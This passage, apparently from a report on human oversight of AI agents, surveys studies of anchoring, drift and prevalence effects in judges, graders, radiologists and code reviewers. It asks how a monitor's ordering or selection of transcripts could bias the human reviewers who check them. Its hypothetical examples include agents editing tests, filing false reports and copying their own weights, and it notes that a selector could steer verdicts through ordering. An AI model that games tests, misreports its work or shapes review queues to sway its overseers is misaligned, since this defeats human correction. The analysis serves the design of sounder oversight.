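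Rodríguez and Blanco (2016), in *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, found contrast. In their study, 152 students chose prison terms for four crimes and then for a violent robbery. Students who started with serious crimes, such as negligent homicide, gave the robber lighter sentences than students who started with milder crimes. But when Evans and Scott (1984), in *Effects of Item Order on the Perceived Seriousness of Crime*, changed the position of several offences in a questionnaire, people's ratings of an offence shifted towards their rating of the one just before it. Order affected the ratings about as much as respondents' demographic characteristics did.

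Case order also affects professional judges. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015) gave American military judges, Arizona judges and Dutch judges two hypothetical cases, an assault and a manslaughter, and reversed the order for half of the judges. The order changed the sentences, which the paper counts among its anchoring results. The Law Project's *The Anchoring Bias and its Effect on Judges* lists increases of 40%, 46% and 443% that seem to come from these three groups, but it gives too little detail to show how typical the largest figure is.

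In another of their experiments, the anchor was simply a number. Newly elected New York judges decided how much to award an injured man for pain and suffering. The median award was $250,000 among judges who read that the law capped awards at $750,000, and $100,000 among those who read nothing about a cap. No judge in either group wanted to award more than $750,000, so the cap did not limit any award. By analogy, a selector's suspicion score shown next to a transcript could pull a reviewer's own score towards it, whatever case came before.

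Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, report five studies with 1,023 participants. They expected order to matter but had no theory for predicting which case in a pair would shift. In the first study, a patient asked a court to let him end his life in hospital so that he could donate his organs. He had multiple sclerosis in one version and depression in the other. In the second study, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate one of their crew. In one version the captain lost a draw and accepted his death, and in the other the captain and the mate killed a sleeping apprentice. Each participant judged both versions of one story, in random order. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

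| Case | Refused or convicted when judged first | Refused or convicted when judged second | Movement relative to the other case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | 38% | 61% | Towards |
| Depression | 79% | 91% | Away |
| Captain | 37% | 48% | Towards |
| Apprentice | 71% | 82% | Away |

The changes in the yes-or-no counts for the two sailors' cases could be due to chance. But when the apprentice case came second, people's ratings of how reasonable the defence was fell clearly, from 51.5 to 36.2 out of 100. Troop and Lagnado therefore conclude that order can pull a verdict towards the one before it, as in the first study (assimilation), or away from it, as in the second (contrast).

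All four cases in these two studies got harsher verdicts when they came second, so people may simply have become stricter after the first case, whatever it was. With only two orders, the studies can't distinguish this explanation from assimilation and contrast. Johnson's study avoids this problem because some students judged an assault after a murder and others judged it after another assault.

Participants' own reports of the effect were also unreliable. In the sailors study, 61% said the first case had not influenced their second verdict, although the order had clearly changed the average rating of the apprentice case.

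### Reviewers and their own first scores

An earlier verdict on the same case could also anchor a later one. Computer science conferences let authors reply to their reviewers, who often don't change their scores afterwards. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial that tested whether anchoring was the reason.

In one experiment, 108 researchers reviewed the same invented paper. Half saw an animated chart in which the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the chart frozen on its first frame, where the rating had reached only 2.23. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. Reviewers had no reason to hold the fault against the paper. Without anchoring, their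 revised scores should have matched those of the group that saw the working chart from the start.

After the repair, the scores were close to the other group's. The score for the quality of the paper's evidence was 1.91 out of 4 with the frozen chart and rose to 2.39 after the repair, compared with 2.35 in the other group. The overall score rose from 5.52 to 5.91 out of 10, compared with 6.04 in the other group. Liu and colleagues found no significant anchoring on either measure.

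The evidence score is fairly reassuring, but the overall score is not. Reviewers disagreed more than Liu and colleagues had expected, and a rough calculation from the spread of scores puts the remaining overall gap between −0.4 and 0.7 points. The original gap was about 0.5 points, so the trial can't rule out that anchoring preserved all of it. The trial is also weak evidence about review order, because nobody moved on to a second paper. It more closely resembles the case of a reviewer who fails an agent's run and then learns that the log was incomplete.

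### What decides the direction

One tempting explanation is that yes-or-no verdicts produce contrast while scores and prison terms produce assimilation, because a number is easier to carry over. The asylum judges, loan officers and Cook County judges all fit. But other studies fill the remaining cells:

| Type of verdict | Away from the previous case | Towards the previous case |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Asylum judges, loan officers, interviewers | Old Bailey juries |
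| Score or prison term | Students in the robbery experiment | Cook County judges, Lausanne professors, Evans and Scott's participants |

Similarity between cases has better support, but mainly as an explanation of how large the effect is. Asylum judges and interviewers leaned further away from their previous decision when the two cases were similar. Cook County judges moved further towards the murder sentence when the next defendant was of the murderer's race, and the pull towards the previous verdict at the Old Bailey came mostly from similar cases. So similarity seems to strengthen the effect in whichever direction the reviewer already leans. Bindler and Hjalmarsson suggest that people who look for similarities move towards the previous decision and people who look for differences move away from it. That may be true, but it is hard to predict the direction this way because it requires knowing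 beforehand what the reviewer will look for.

The extremity of the earlier case doesn't explain why the results differ either, because a murder preceded the other cases both in Cook County and in experiments that looked for contrast. The time between cases might matter, since the interviewers' contrast almost disappeared overnight while the Cook County effect lasted for weeks. Perhaps contrast is brief and assimilation lasts longer, but the Old Bailey evidence counts against this, because the juries' most recent verdict had the strongest pull.

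Another guess, from Rodríguez and Blanco, is that people assimilate when they combine several pieces of information into one judgement, and contrast when they judge each piece separately. But the Cook County judges and the Old Bailey juries judged each case separately and still assimilated. None of these studies reversed the direction of the effect by randomly varying one of the proposed factors. Troop and Lagnado drew people's attention to the facts they thought had caused their order effects, but this did not reproduce the effects.

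Evidence from work closer to reviewing AI outputs is very limited. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored texts for subjectivity, and one of them noticed giving lower scores after several highly subjective texts in a row. That is contrast, but one person's impression of it is only some reason to expect contrast when reviewers score a long series of short texts, and much less reason to expect it after a single shocking transcript.

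A company therefore can't work out from theory whether putting the worst runs first will make its reviewers lenient or harsh. Geiser (2022) found that people gave more similar prison sentences to two crimes when they judged the worse one first. This suggests that reviewers might also give more similar verdicts to serious and less serious runs when the queue starts with the worst, though applying the finding to agent transcripts is a guess. A selector that tried to push verdicts in a particular direction couldn't reliably predict the effect of its ordering either, unless it could observe how reviewers responded.

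A company testing for the effect also shouldn't rely on one average across all its reviewers. Suppose half of them are 10 percentage points more likely to fail a run after failing the previous one than after passing it, and the other half are 10 points less likely. The average effect is zero, but if they fail half of all runs, the review order would reverse about 5% of their verdicts, or ten of the 200 that the software company's reviewers reach in a day.

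## How judgement drifts from the start of a queue to its end

Contrast and assimilation make a verdict depend on particular earlier cases. *Drift* is a gradual change in a reviewer's standard or care from the start of a queue to its end. A reviewer may judge the hundredth case by a different standard from the first, or give it less attention. A selector that ranks cases determines which ones people read while they are fresh and which ones they read last, so drift gives it another way to affect verdicts.

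Drift can come from fatigue, in which case a break should help. It can also occur because the reviewer is still calibrating their standard. Someone who has read three agent transcripts doesn't yet know what a typical one looks like, so their standard shifts as they read more, and a break would not fix that. Reviewers who are not tired may also read later cases less carefully because they are short of time or think they have already found what they were looking for.

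### Stricter or less careful

A change in a reviewer's standard and a loss of care look different in a company's figures. Suppose half the runs in a queue should fail, and a reviewer starts the day by failing 80% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones. The last two rows show two ways the day could end.

| | Bad runs failed | Good runs failed | All runs failed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
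| Start of the day | 80% | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| End, if stricter | 90% | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| End, if less careful | 60% | 30% | 45% | 65% |

A company that tracks only the failure rate would notice the stricter reviewer, who is right as often as before, but miss the careless one, who makes more than twice as many mistakes. To notice the careless reviewer, someone has to know the right verdict on at least some cases.

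### Thirty million grades

Canvas is software that universities use to collect and grade students' work. By default, its grading tool lists submissions alphabetically by surname, so graders who keep that order reach students with surnames late in the alphabet last. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li used this default to look for drift in grading at the University of Michigan between 2014 and 2022. Of the 30 million records of work graded by people, the main analysis of grading position uses about 4.4 million, from queues of 5 to 60 submissions.

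Pei and colleagues measured scores in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores on an assignment spread. They adjusted for the grader, the class size and the student's background and other grades. Compared with the first ten submissions a grader marked, later ones scored lower:

| Position in the queue | All queues | Queues in near-random order |
|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 |
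| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 |

These figures alone don't prove drift. Nobody had shuffled the submissions in the near-random queues; the graders had jumped around the list. If they tended to put off weak or confusing work, scores would fall towards the end even if their standards stayed the same. Late submissions could have the same effect, though when Pei and colleagues excluded the last 10% to arrive, the final group still scored 0.18 standard deviations below the first.

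Surnames give a better test, because they determine a student's place in an alphabetical queue and should have little to do with the quality of the work. Students whose surnames began with A came eighth on average in these queues, and those with Z came fortieth. Comparing average scores by surname would still be misleading. Students from U to Z had the highest raw average of any surname group, even though graders usually reached them late, but this group included many more international students than the A-to-E group and probably differed in other ways that affect grades.

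So Pei and colleagues compared each surname group's scores in alphabetical queues with the same group's scores in near-random ones. Alphabetical order raised the scores of A-to-E students by 0.016 standard deviations and lowered those of U-to-Z students by 0.017. *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024), a news item from the university's School of Information (UMSI), reports these shifts as about 0.3 points up and 0.3 down, a gap of 0.6 points out of 100. About 5% of graders worked from Z to A, and among them the gap reversed, which is hard to explain by anything but the order.

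The draft's text gives the surname effects as about 0.15 standard deviations, ten times the size in its detailed results. The smaller figure must be right, because if the larger one were, a gap of 0.6 points would mean that scores on a typical assignment had a standard deviation of only about 2 points, instead of about 18.

On that scale, the fall of 0.21 standard deviations between the first ten submissions and the last ten equals roughly 4 points. The surname gap is much smaller because most queues were short and the surname groups overlapped in them. Combining the position estimates with each group's usual places in the queue gives an expected surname gap of about 0.04 standard deviations, close to the 0.03 that Pei and colleagues found. This agreement suggests that most of the decline by position is real drift.

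### Harsher comments and more complaints

Graders' comments changed too. A language model rated those on submissions 51 to 60 as 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 standard deviations less polite than those on the first ten. Grading in alphabetical order also made comments to students with surnames from U to Z slightly more negative and less polite, so this result passes the surname test.

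The evidence on complaints is weaker. Lower scores could mean that graders had become better at spotting mistakes, so Pei and colleagues looked at how often students asked for a regrade. Requests rose by about 3 per 1,000 submissions between the first ten places and the last ten, a large relative increase, since well under 1% of students seem to have made one. But the study dates each submission by the last time the grader changed its score. If a grader corrected a score after a complaint, the submission would move to the end of the queue in the data, and its late position would seem to have caused the complaint. The surname comparison mostly avoids this problem, and the result nearly disappears in it. In alphabetical queues, students with surnames from A to E complained slightly less, but those from U to Z did not clearly complain more.

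Scores fell with position in every subject area. According to The Hechinger Report, the surname penalty was larger in the social sciences and humanities than in engineering, science and medicine. Pei and colleagues suggest that essays leave more to the grader's judgement than technical problems do. By analogy, drift should be larger when reviewers decide how serious an agent's deception was than when they check whether its code runs.

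Pei told UMSI that he and his colleagues suspect fatigue, but they had no measure of how tired the graders were. The study was still under revision at the journal *Management Science* when The Hechinger Report covered it.

### The parole boards

The most famous evidence of drift comes from Israeli parole boards, and it is much less reliable than the Canvas result. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges over 50 days. Breaks for a morning snack and lunch split each day into three sessions. Judges ruled for the prisoner about 65% of the time at the start of a session. The rate fell almost to zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

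Danziger and colleagues suggested that making decisions wore the judges down, and that they then fell back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner's situation unchanged. Favourable rulings did seem to take more work. They took 7.4 minutes on average, against 5.2 for unfavourable ones, and their written verdicts were nearly twice as long.

This explanation depends on strong and weak cases being spread evenly through each session. Danziger and colleagues argued that they were, because judges heard cases mostly in the order the prisoners' lawyers arrived and chose their breaks without knowing what came next. The seriousness of the crime, the time served and the number of earlier prison terms also showed no pattern that could explain the decline.

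Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied in the same year after interviewing people involved in the hearings, including a judge. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) reports that they learned that prisoners without lawyers usually went last in each session and were less likely to win parole. Judges also tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break. Danziger and colleagues answered that the decline remained after they adjusted for legal representation. But they did not report the size of the adjusted decline, which Glöckner thinks must have been smaller.

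### A judge with no bias at all

Glöckner then showed that much of the pattern could appear even if the order were random and the judge perfectly consistent. He simulated a judge who hears 10,000 cases, of which 36% deserve a favourable ruling. That share matches the real data, as does the longer time that favourable rulings take. Sessions last at most 60 minutes. If the next case would run past that limit, the judge takes a break and hears it first in the next session.

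With five minutes left, the judge can fit in 46% of the unfavourable cases but only 12% of the favourable ones, so only about 13% of the cases that still fit are favourable. The long cases that the judge puts off go to the start of the next session and raise the favourable rate there. Since some sessions end after a few cases and others after many, the effect spreads over many positions. Sessions with many cases also contain many quick refusals, so refusals dominate the latest positions. The favourable rate therefore falls steeply within each session and recovers after each break, even if the judges are never tired or hungry.

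For this to happen in a real court, the judge or a clerk must be able to guess roughly how long the next case will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. Danziger and colleagues say judges had no details in advance, so Glöckner also simulated a judge who can't guess and stops after running over time. The favourable rate still fell by about 15 points, because he copied a step from the original analysis, which left out the last 5% of cases in each session to avoid plotting tiny samples. The case that runs over time is more likely to be a long, favourable one, so this step removes favourable rulings from the end of the session.

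This step also affects the headline figure. Danziger and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that if they plotted only 80% of the cases in each session, the fall would be about 45 points instead of 65.

Glöckner estimates that time management could explain a drop of 15 to 45 points, which is only part of the original result. His simulated sessions started at a favourable rate of about 45% rather than the original 65%, and putting off long cases can hardly explain why prisoners did so well first thing in the morning. Nobody could settle the matter by reanalysing the data, because the people who supplied the records did not let Danziger and colleagues share them. The 65-point fall in the parole study is therefore a poor guide to how much a company's reviewers would drift.

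### Bail hearings in an American city

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022), a later study with far more data, examined 96,318 hearings at which 41 judges decided whether to release defendants before trial without conditions. Meal times were fixed, with lunch from 1pm to 2:15pm and dinner from 9:15pm to 10:15pm, and judges generally couldn't put off a long case until after the meal. Judges heard defendants roughly in the order of their arrest.

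The raw release rate fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9am and 11am, which looks a little like the parole result. But the mix of cases also changed over the day, including the share of felonies and of defendants with a public lawyer. After adjusting for these and other differences, Shroff and Vamvourellis estimated a decline of about 6 points between 10am and 1pm, and another of about 6 points between 6pm and 9:15pm. They had too few hearings in the first hour of a session to estimate it precisely, so the raw and adjusted figures cover different hours. In the sessions after lunch and after dinner, the release rate did not fall.

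The release rate did not recover after meals either. It was only 0.5 points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before (95% interval −2 to 3 points). If fatigue caused the morning decline, an hour's rest and a meal should have reversed some of it. The dinner result was similar, though some judges seem to have worked through dinner.

Shroff and Vamvourellis also tested whether judges relied more on the prosecutor as they tired. In 39,157 hearings with a record of what the prosecutor wanted, judges were no more likely to agree with the prosecutor late in a session than early in it. A human reviewer who reads a transcript that a monitor has flagged is in a somewhat similar position, because the reviewer also has another party's recommendation before deciding. The bail result is mild evidence against the idea that tired reviewers will simply approve whatever the monitor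 suggests. The evidence is limited because judges often overruled prosecutors, releasing more than 40% of the defendants for whom prosecutors wanted bail, and reviewers may trust a monitor much more than those judges trusted prosecutors.

### How a chosen order hides its own effect

In both courts, plotting verdicts against position alone made the drift look larger than it was, because the cases also changed with position. A queue sorted by severity has the same problem, because the sorting ties each case's severity to its position.

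The software company could adjust for each run's suspicion score, much as Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the charge and the defendant's record. That works only if the score captures everything about a run that affects the verdict. A court records facts such as the charge separately from the order of cases, but a ranking model may respond to details of a transcript that the company's data doesn't record elsewhere.

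The Canvas study could measure the effect of order because some graders ignored the default order and a few reversed it. If a selector ranks every queue in the same way and every reviewer works from the top, the company has no such comparison, so whoever chose the order has also hidden its effect from simple analysis, intentionally or not.

Reviewers can add to the problem by putting off long transcripts late in the day and leaving them for the morning. If long transcripts are more likely to contain misbehaviour, the failure rate will fall every afternoon and rise again the next morning. Glöckner's simulated judge seemed to tire for the same reason. A company that saw this pattern might order more breaks even though its reviewers' judgement had not changed.

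Reviewers may not be able to tell whether their own judgement drifts over a queue. Danziger and colleagues asked 16 parole board members how a case's position related to the ruling. Fifteen thought there was no relation, and one thought later cases did better. The fifteen may have missed a real bias, or been right that position itself made little difference.

### A standard that is still settling

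Even a tireless and careful reviewer can score the same case differently at different positions. Jingyan Wang and Ashwin Pananjady explain how in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*. In their model, a reviewer scores each case against the ones already seen and can't go back to change earlier scores. The score for the case in position *t* is

score = *r* / (*t* + 1) + noise,

where *r* is the case's rank among the first *t* cases, counting from the worst. The first case always has *r* = 1, so apart from noise it scores 1/2 however good or bad it is, because the reviewer has nothing to compare it with.

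Suppose a reviewer sees five agent runs whose true ranks, from worst (1) to best (5), are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 2, in that order. Without noise, the scores are:

| Position | True rank | Rank so far | Score given | Score if the reviewer had seen all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Second | 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Third | 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fourth | 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
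| Fifth | 2 | 2 of 5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The worst run gets 0.50 and the second-worst gets 0.33, so their scores are the wrong way round, even though the reviewer has made no avoidable mistake. Wang and Pananjady prove that this formula gives scores with the smallest possible average squared error when every order is equally likely and the reviewer knows nothing about the cases beforehand.

The simple calibration in this model can't explain why later students on Canvas got lower grades. When cases arrive in random order, each new one is equally likely to take any rank among those seen so far, so the average score is 0.5 at every position, even though scores spread out as the reviewer learns the range. Calibration could explain the lower grades if graders began by expecting weaker work than they received, because they would be generous at first and raise their standards as they learned how good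 the work was.

### Testing the model with circles

Wang and Pananjady tested the model on online workers, who saw circles one at a time and judged how large each was compared with the whole set. The workers chose one of ten bands, from the smallest tenth (1) to the largest (10). They couldn't change earlier answers, and they were paid more for accuracy. The task has correct answers and needs little effort, so drift in their judgements probably comes from calibration, not fatigue.

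In the first experiment, 240 workers saw five circles in every possible order. The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Workers avoided extreme scores until they had seen more of the range. If reviewers of AI outputs do the same, a new reviewer will score a terrible run too leniently near the start of their first queue.

In another experiment, 25 workers scored the same five large circles twice, in different random orders, with the repeats presented as new circles. The average score fell from 7.9 the first time to 6.8 the second. The workers had started with some idea of how large a circle should be and adjusted their standard when they found that these were all large. Another 25 workers, who saw five small circles before the five large ones, gave the large ones an average of 9.0.

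The third experiment used the order in the table above. Only 10 of 50 workers gave the first and last circles scores in the right order. Poor memory was part of the reason, since half the workers couldn't say afterwards which of the two was larger. But 16 of the 25 who did remember had scored them wrongly. When the experimenters swapped the two circles, so that the smallest came last, 49 of 50 workers scored them correctly.

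A ranked queue is an extreme case for this model. Suppose one reviewer works through 200 runs that a selector has perfectly sorted from worst to best. Each run is the best so far, so the run in position *t* scores *t*/(*t* + 1). The edited test, in position 41, would score 0.98, although 159 of the 200 runs are better and a reviewer who had seen them all would give it 0.20. Experience would reduce this error but not remove it. If the reviewer had already seen 200 similar runs of evenly spread quality, the edited test would score about a third.

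Real reviewers would probably drift less than this. They may know that the queue starts with the worst runs, and a written definition of failure gives them a standard that doesn't depend on the queue. The formula also leaves out assimilation, which could make them harsher after a series of bad runs. Still, the example shows how a reviewer who judges by comparison could become too lenient in a worst-first queue, even without getting tired.

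### Correcting the scores afterwards

Wang and Pananjady use the model's formula for the bias to infer the cases' ranking from their scores. Their algorithm goes through the scores in the order the reviewer gave them. For each score, it finds the rank *r* whose predicted score, *r*/(*t* + 1), is closest to the actual score, and inserts the case at that rank in a growing list.

In the five-run example, the first four scores put the runs in the order they arrived, each better than the one before. The fifth score is 0.33, which matches 2/6, so the algorithm inserts the fifth run second from the bottom, and the list is now in the true order. Any fifth score between 0.25 and about 0.42 would put the run in the same position, so some noise does no harm.

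Real reviewers arrive with experience, so a second version of the algorithm treats them as having already seen *n* cases and replaces *t* + 1 with *n* + *t* + 1. A larger *n* means a smaller correction, but *n* is hard to choose. In the first circle experiment, where the orders were balanced, ranking by raw scores worked well and the algorithm overcorrected, especially when *n* was small. In the experiment with large circles, assuming no experience gave poor results, while setting *n* to 5 or 10 beat the raw scores. The algorithm also beat the raw scores on the order chosen to mislead workers.

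So the correction helps most when the order is unfair and someone knows roughly how much experience the reviewer has. It doesn't model fatigue, careless reading or anchoring on an earlier score. Wang and Pananjady recommend it as an extra check rather than a replacement for the raw scores. For example, a company could re-review runs whose corrected rank differs greatly from their original rank. The algorithm produces a ranking, so a company that needs pass-or-fail verdicts would still have to choose a cutoff.

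### The last file in a code review

The evidence closest to reviewing AI outputs comes from programmers reviewing each other's code. A *pull request* is a proposed set of changes to a program, often spread over several files, and tools such as GitHub show the files in alphabetical order. *First Come First Served* (2022) analysed 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects. Files near the top received more comments than files further down, even after adjustments for factors such as the number of lines added.

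Fewer comments on later files might not mean less careful reading, since a reviewer who has pointed out a mistake in the first file may not repeat it in the fifth. The study therefore included an experiment in which 106 participants reviewed code with two unrelated defects in different files. Some participants saw one defective file first and the other last, and the rest saw them in the opposite positions. Position made no difference for one type of defect. For the other, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last. For example, if 50% of participants found that defect when its file came first, about 26% would find it when the file came last.

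This drift is a loss of care, because participants were more likely to miss a defect when it came at the end of a pull request. It had the opposite effect from the drift on Canvas, where students at the end of the queue lost marks. It is therefore unsafe to assume that reviewers become harsher later in a queue in AI oversight, where their main job is often to find problems in the work.

The files in a pull request are parts of one case, so the experiment measures drift within a case, not across a queue. Drift within a case may be just as relevant to agent transcripts, which are often far longer than a pull request. If a monitoring model gives the reviewer excerpts instead of the whole transcript, their order could affect whether the reviewer notices the edited test, even when the run comes first in the queue.

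## How the mix of selected cases changes the standard

The mix of cases in a review queue can affect verdicts even when the order is random. Suppose the software company shuffles its reviewers' 200 runs every day. Nine in ten runs are harmless on Monday, nine in ten show serious misconduct on Tuesday, and the same edited test appears on both days. If reviewers are more likely to fail it on one of those days, the mix of cases has changed their standard, which is a selection effect.

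Three known effects could change a reviewer's standard. The first is a contrast effect, in which the reviewer judges each case against everything they usually see, not just the previous case. The second, the *prevalence effect*, is the tendency to miss more of the things one is looking for when they are rare. (Prevalence is the share of cases in a queue that are of a given kind, such as truly harmful.) A reviewer who finds almost nothing wrong all day comes to expect nothing wrong, and wants stronger evidence before failing a run. The third, the *test-taker's effect*, is closely related to the gambler's fallacy and is named after students who distrust a long streak of the same answer in a multiple-choice exam and change a correct answer to break it up. A reviewer who has passed thirty runs in a row may start to doubt those verdicts and fail the next borderline run.

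| Effect | Edited test among harmless runs | Edited test among serious misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judging relative to the caseload | Fails more often | Passes more often |
| Prevalence effect | Passes more often | Fails more often |
| Test-taker's effect | Fails more often | Passes more often |

The prevalence effect shifts verdicts in the opposite direction from caseload comparison and the test-taker's effect, so verdicts alone can show whether it outweighs the other two combined. Those two shift verdicts in the same direction, so they are hard to separate using verdicts alone.

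### Judges who started with milder cases

The psychologist Allen Parducci gave two groups of students different lists of 18 acts and asked them to rate how wrong each act was. Six acts were on both lists. The other twelve were mild on one list, such as cheating at solitaire, and much nastier on the other, such as using guns on striking workers. Parducci told the students to rate each act as if it were the only one, but students with the nastier list still rated the shared acts more leniently (recounted in Leibovitch 2017, *Punishing on a Curve*).

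It is harder to show that judges do this, because a judge who hears only minor crimes may sit in a different town, with different prosecutors, from one who hears murders. Leibovitch (2016), in *Relative Judgments*, avoided this problem by studying newly elected judges in Pennsylvania. Their courts assign cases at random, so all judges in a district get a similar mix in the long run, but in the first few months some get more serious cases by chance. Pennsylvania scores the seriousness of each offence from 1 to 14, and Leibovitch used these scores to pair judges who had started in the same district and year, one with serious cases and the other with mild ones. Their caseloads evened out after about three months on average, and Leibovitch compared only the sentences given after that.

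The judges who had started with milder cases gave sentences two months longer, or 25% of the eight-month average. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to go above the standard range in the state's sentencing guidelines. The gap took about six months to disappear.

So contrast can last for months, which counts against the guess that only assimilation lasts. The result also seems to conflict with the Cook County study, where judges became harsher after sentencing a murderer. Both findings could be right if one shocking case pushes sentences up for a few weeks, while regularly seeing grave cases makes ordinary ones look milder. Nobody seems to have tested both effects in the same court.

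The 25% figure comes from comparing judges at opposite extremes of luck in the cases they drew, so ordinary variation in a caseload should have a smaller effect. New judges also have few earlier cases to compare with, which probably makes them easier to sway. But Leibovitch measured sentences after the caseloads had evened out, and the gap may have been larger before then. A selector that keeps sending a lopsided mix would prevent the reviewer's standard from recovering.

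The mix can also change which features of a case matter to reviewers. Leibovitch draws on research showing that people sort things by the features that differ between them and pay less attention to shared features. If every run in a queue involved an edited test, reviewers might judge the runs mainly on whether the agent admitted the edit, and pass a run that they would have failed in a more varied queue.

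In another old study that Leibovitch cites, a doctor examined 389 children and decided which of them needed their tonsils out. A second doctor examined the children the first had cleared, and a third examined those the second had cleared. Each doctor recommended surgery for about half of the children they saw. At that rate, only about 50 of the 389 would have been cleared by all three. The doctors may have picked out the worst half of whatever group they saw, but doctors who decided at random would have produced the same figures, so this is weaker evidence than the sentencing study.

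### Rare targets and missed cancers

Most research on the prevalence effect comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a bag or a tumour in an X-ray. Researchers separate two things that could change when targets become rare. *Sensitivity* is how well people can tell targets from everything else. The *threshold* is how much evidence they want before they report a target. Both come from the hit rate (the share of targets that people report) and the false-alarm rate (the share of other cases that they wrongly report):

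sensitivity = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

threshold = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched when targets were rare (in at most 30% of cases) and when about half of the cases contained one. The threshold for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while sensitivity showed no clear change. Professionals shifted about as much as novices. The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the largest shifts, which suggests that studies with weak results may have gone unpublished. The analysis also lacked usable data for more than half of the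 qualifying comparisons.

The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough to keep cancers at about 1% of cases. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory, and the rest by at least one.

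False alarms rose from 20% in the clinic to 27% in the laboratory, though this could be chance. By the formulas above, the threshold fell from 0.16 to −0.28, as the prevalence effect predicts, but sensitivity also rose, from about 1.4 to 1.8. With only 50 cancers, the rise in sensitivity could also be chance. Or the radiologists may have read more carefully in the study than in a routine batch, in which case prevalence explains only part of the extra misses in the clinic. Evans and colleagues accept that the two settings differed in other ways, but argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real.

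Newly trained airport screeners were also better at finding banned objects when there were more of them. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test with five sets of bags, in which only the fourth contained many threats. The screeners did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth.

The effect also works in reverse. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) cites an experiment in which people raised more false alarms when 98% of simulated bags contained a target. They did not answer faster even though they answered "target" almost every time, which suggests that the false alarms did not come from rushing.

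How often people miss a target may depend on how rare that kind of target is, rather than how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game in which players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Reviewers could therefore see a queue full of genuine misconduct, mostly edited tests and false reports, and still be poor at noticing the one agent that copied its own weights to another server.

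### What happens without feedback

In many of these experiments, people learned after each case whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more in studies that gave this feedback than in studies that didn't. A person who is repeatedly told that "no target" was correct soon learns that targets are rare.

Reviewers of AI outputs seldom get this kind of feedback. Security staff who check IDs seldom get it either, according to *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of professionals who failed to detect rare fakes.

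Without feedback, the effect can disappear or change direction. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, asked novices and medical experts to pick out abnormal blood cells. The share of abnormal cells fell from 50% to 20% during the task, and nobody told the participants. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to call a cell abnormal, though experts less so. Without feedback, neither group changed much. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found the same pattern with feedback and a weak shift in the opposite direction without it.

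Psychologists call that opposite shift *prevalence-induced concept change*. When one kind of case becomes rare, people expand their idea of it to include more doubtful cases. Lyu and colleagues describe the original experiments by Levari and colleagues, in which people called more purple dots blue as blue dots became rare, and judged more of the ambiguous research proposals unethical as unethical ones became rare. Judging an agent's conduct is much more like deciding whether a proposal is unethical than like spotting a gun in a bag.

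The shift seems stronger when a category has no clear boundary, though Lyu and colleagues consider it less consistent across tasks than the ordinary prevalence effect. Knowing the true rate can also replace feedback. The radiologists in the mammography study got almost no feedback, but they knew from their careers that cancer is rare.

### How a model builds a lopsided queue

The simplest version of learning to defer uses a score between 0 and 1. A monitor might pass every run with a misconduct score below 0.2, fail every run above 0.9, and send people everything in between. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) set two such cutoffs for a model that detects animals in wildlife photographs. They tried many pairs and kept the one that gave the highest combined accuracy without sending people more than a fixed share of the images.

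Such calculations usually assume that people will be as accurate on the deferred cases as they were on the same cases before. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption by asking first whether deferral rules produce unbalanced sets of cases, and then whether such sets make people less accurate.

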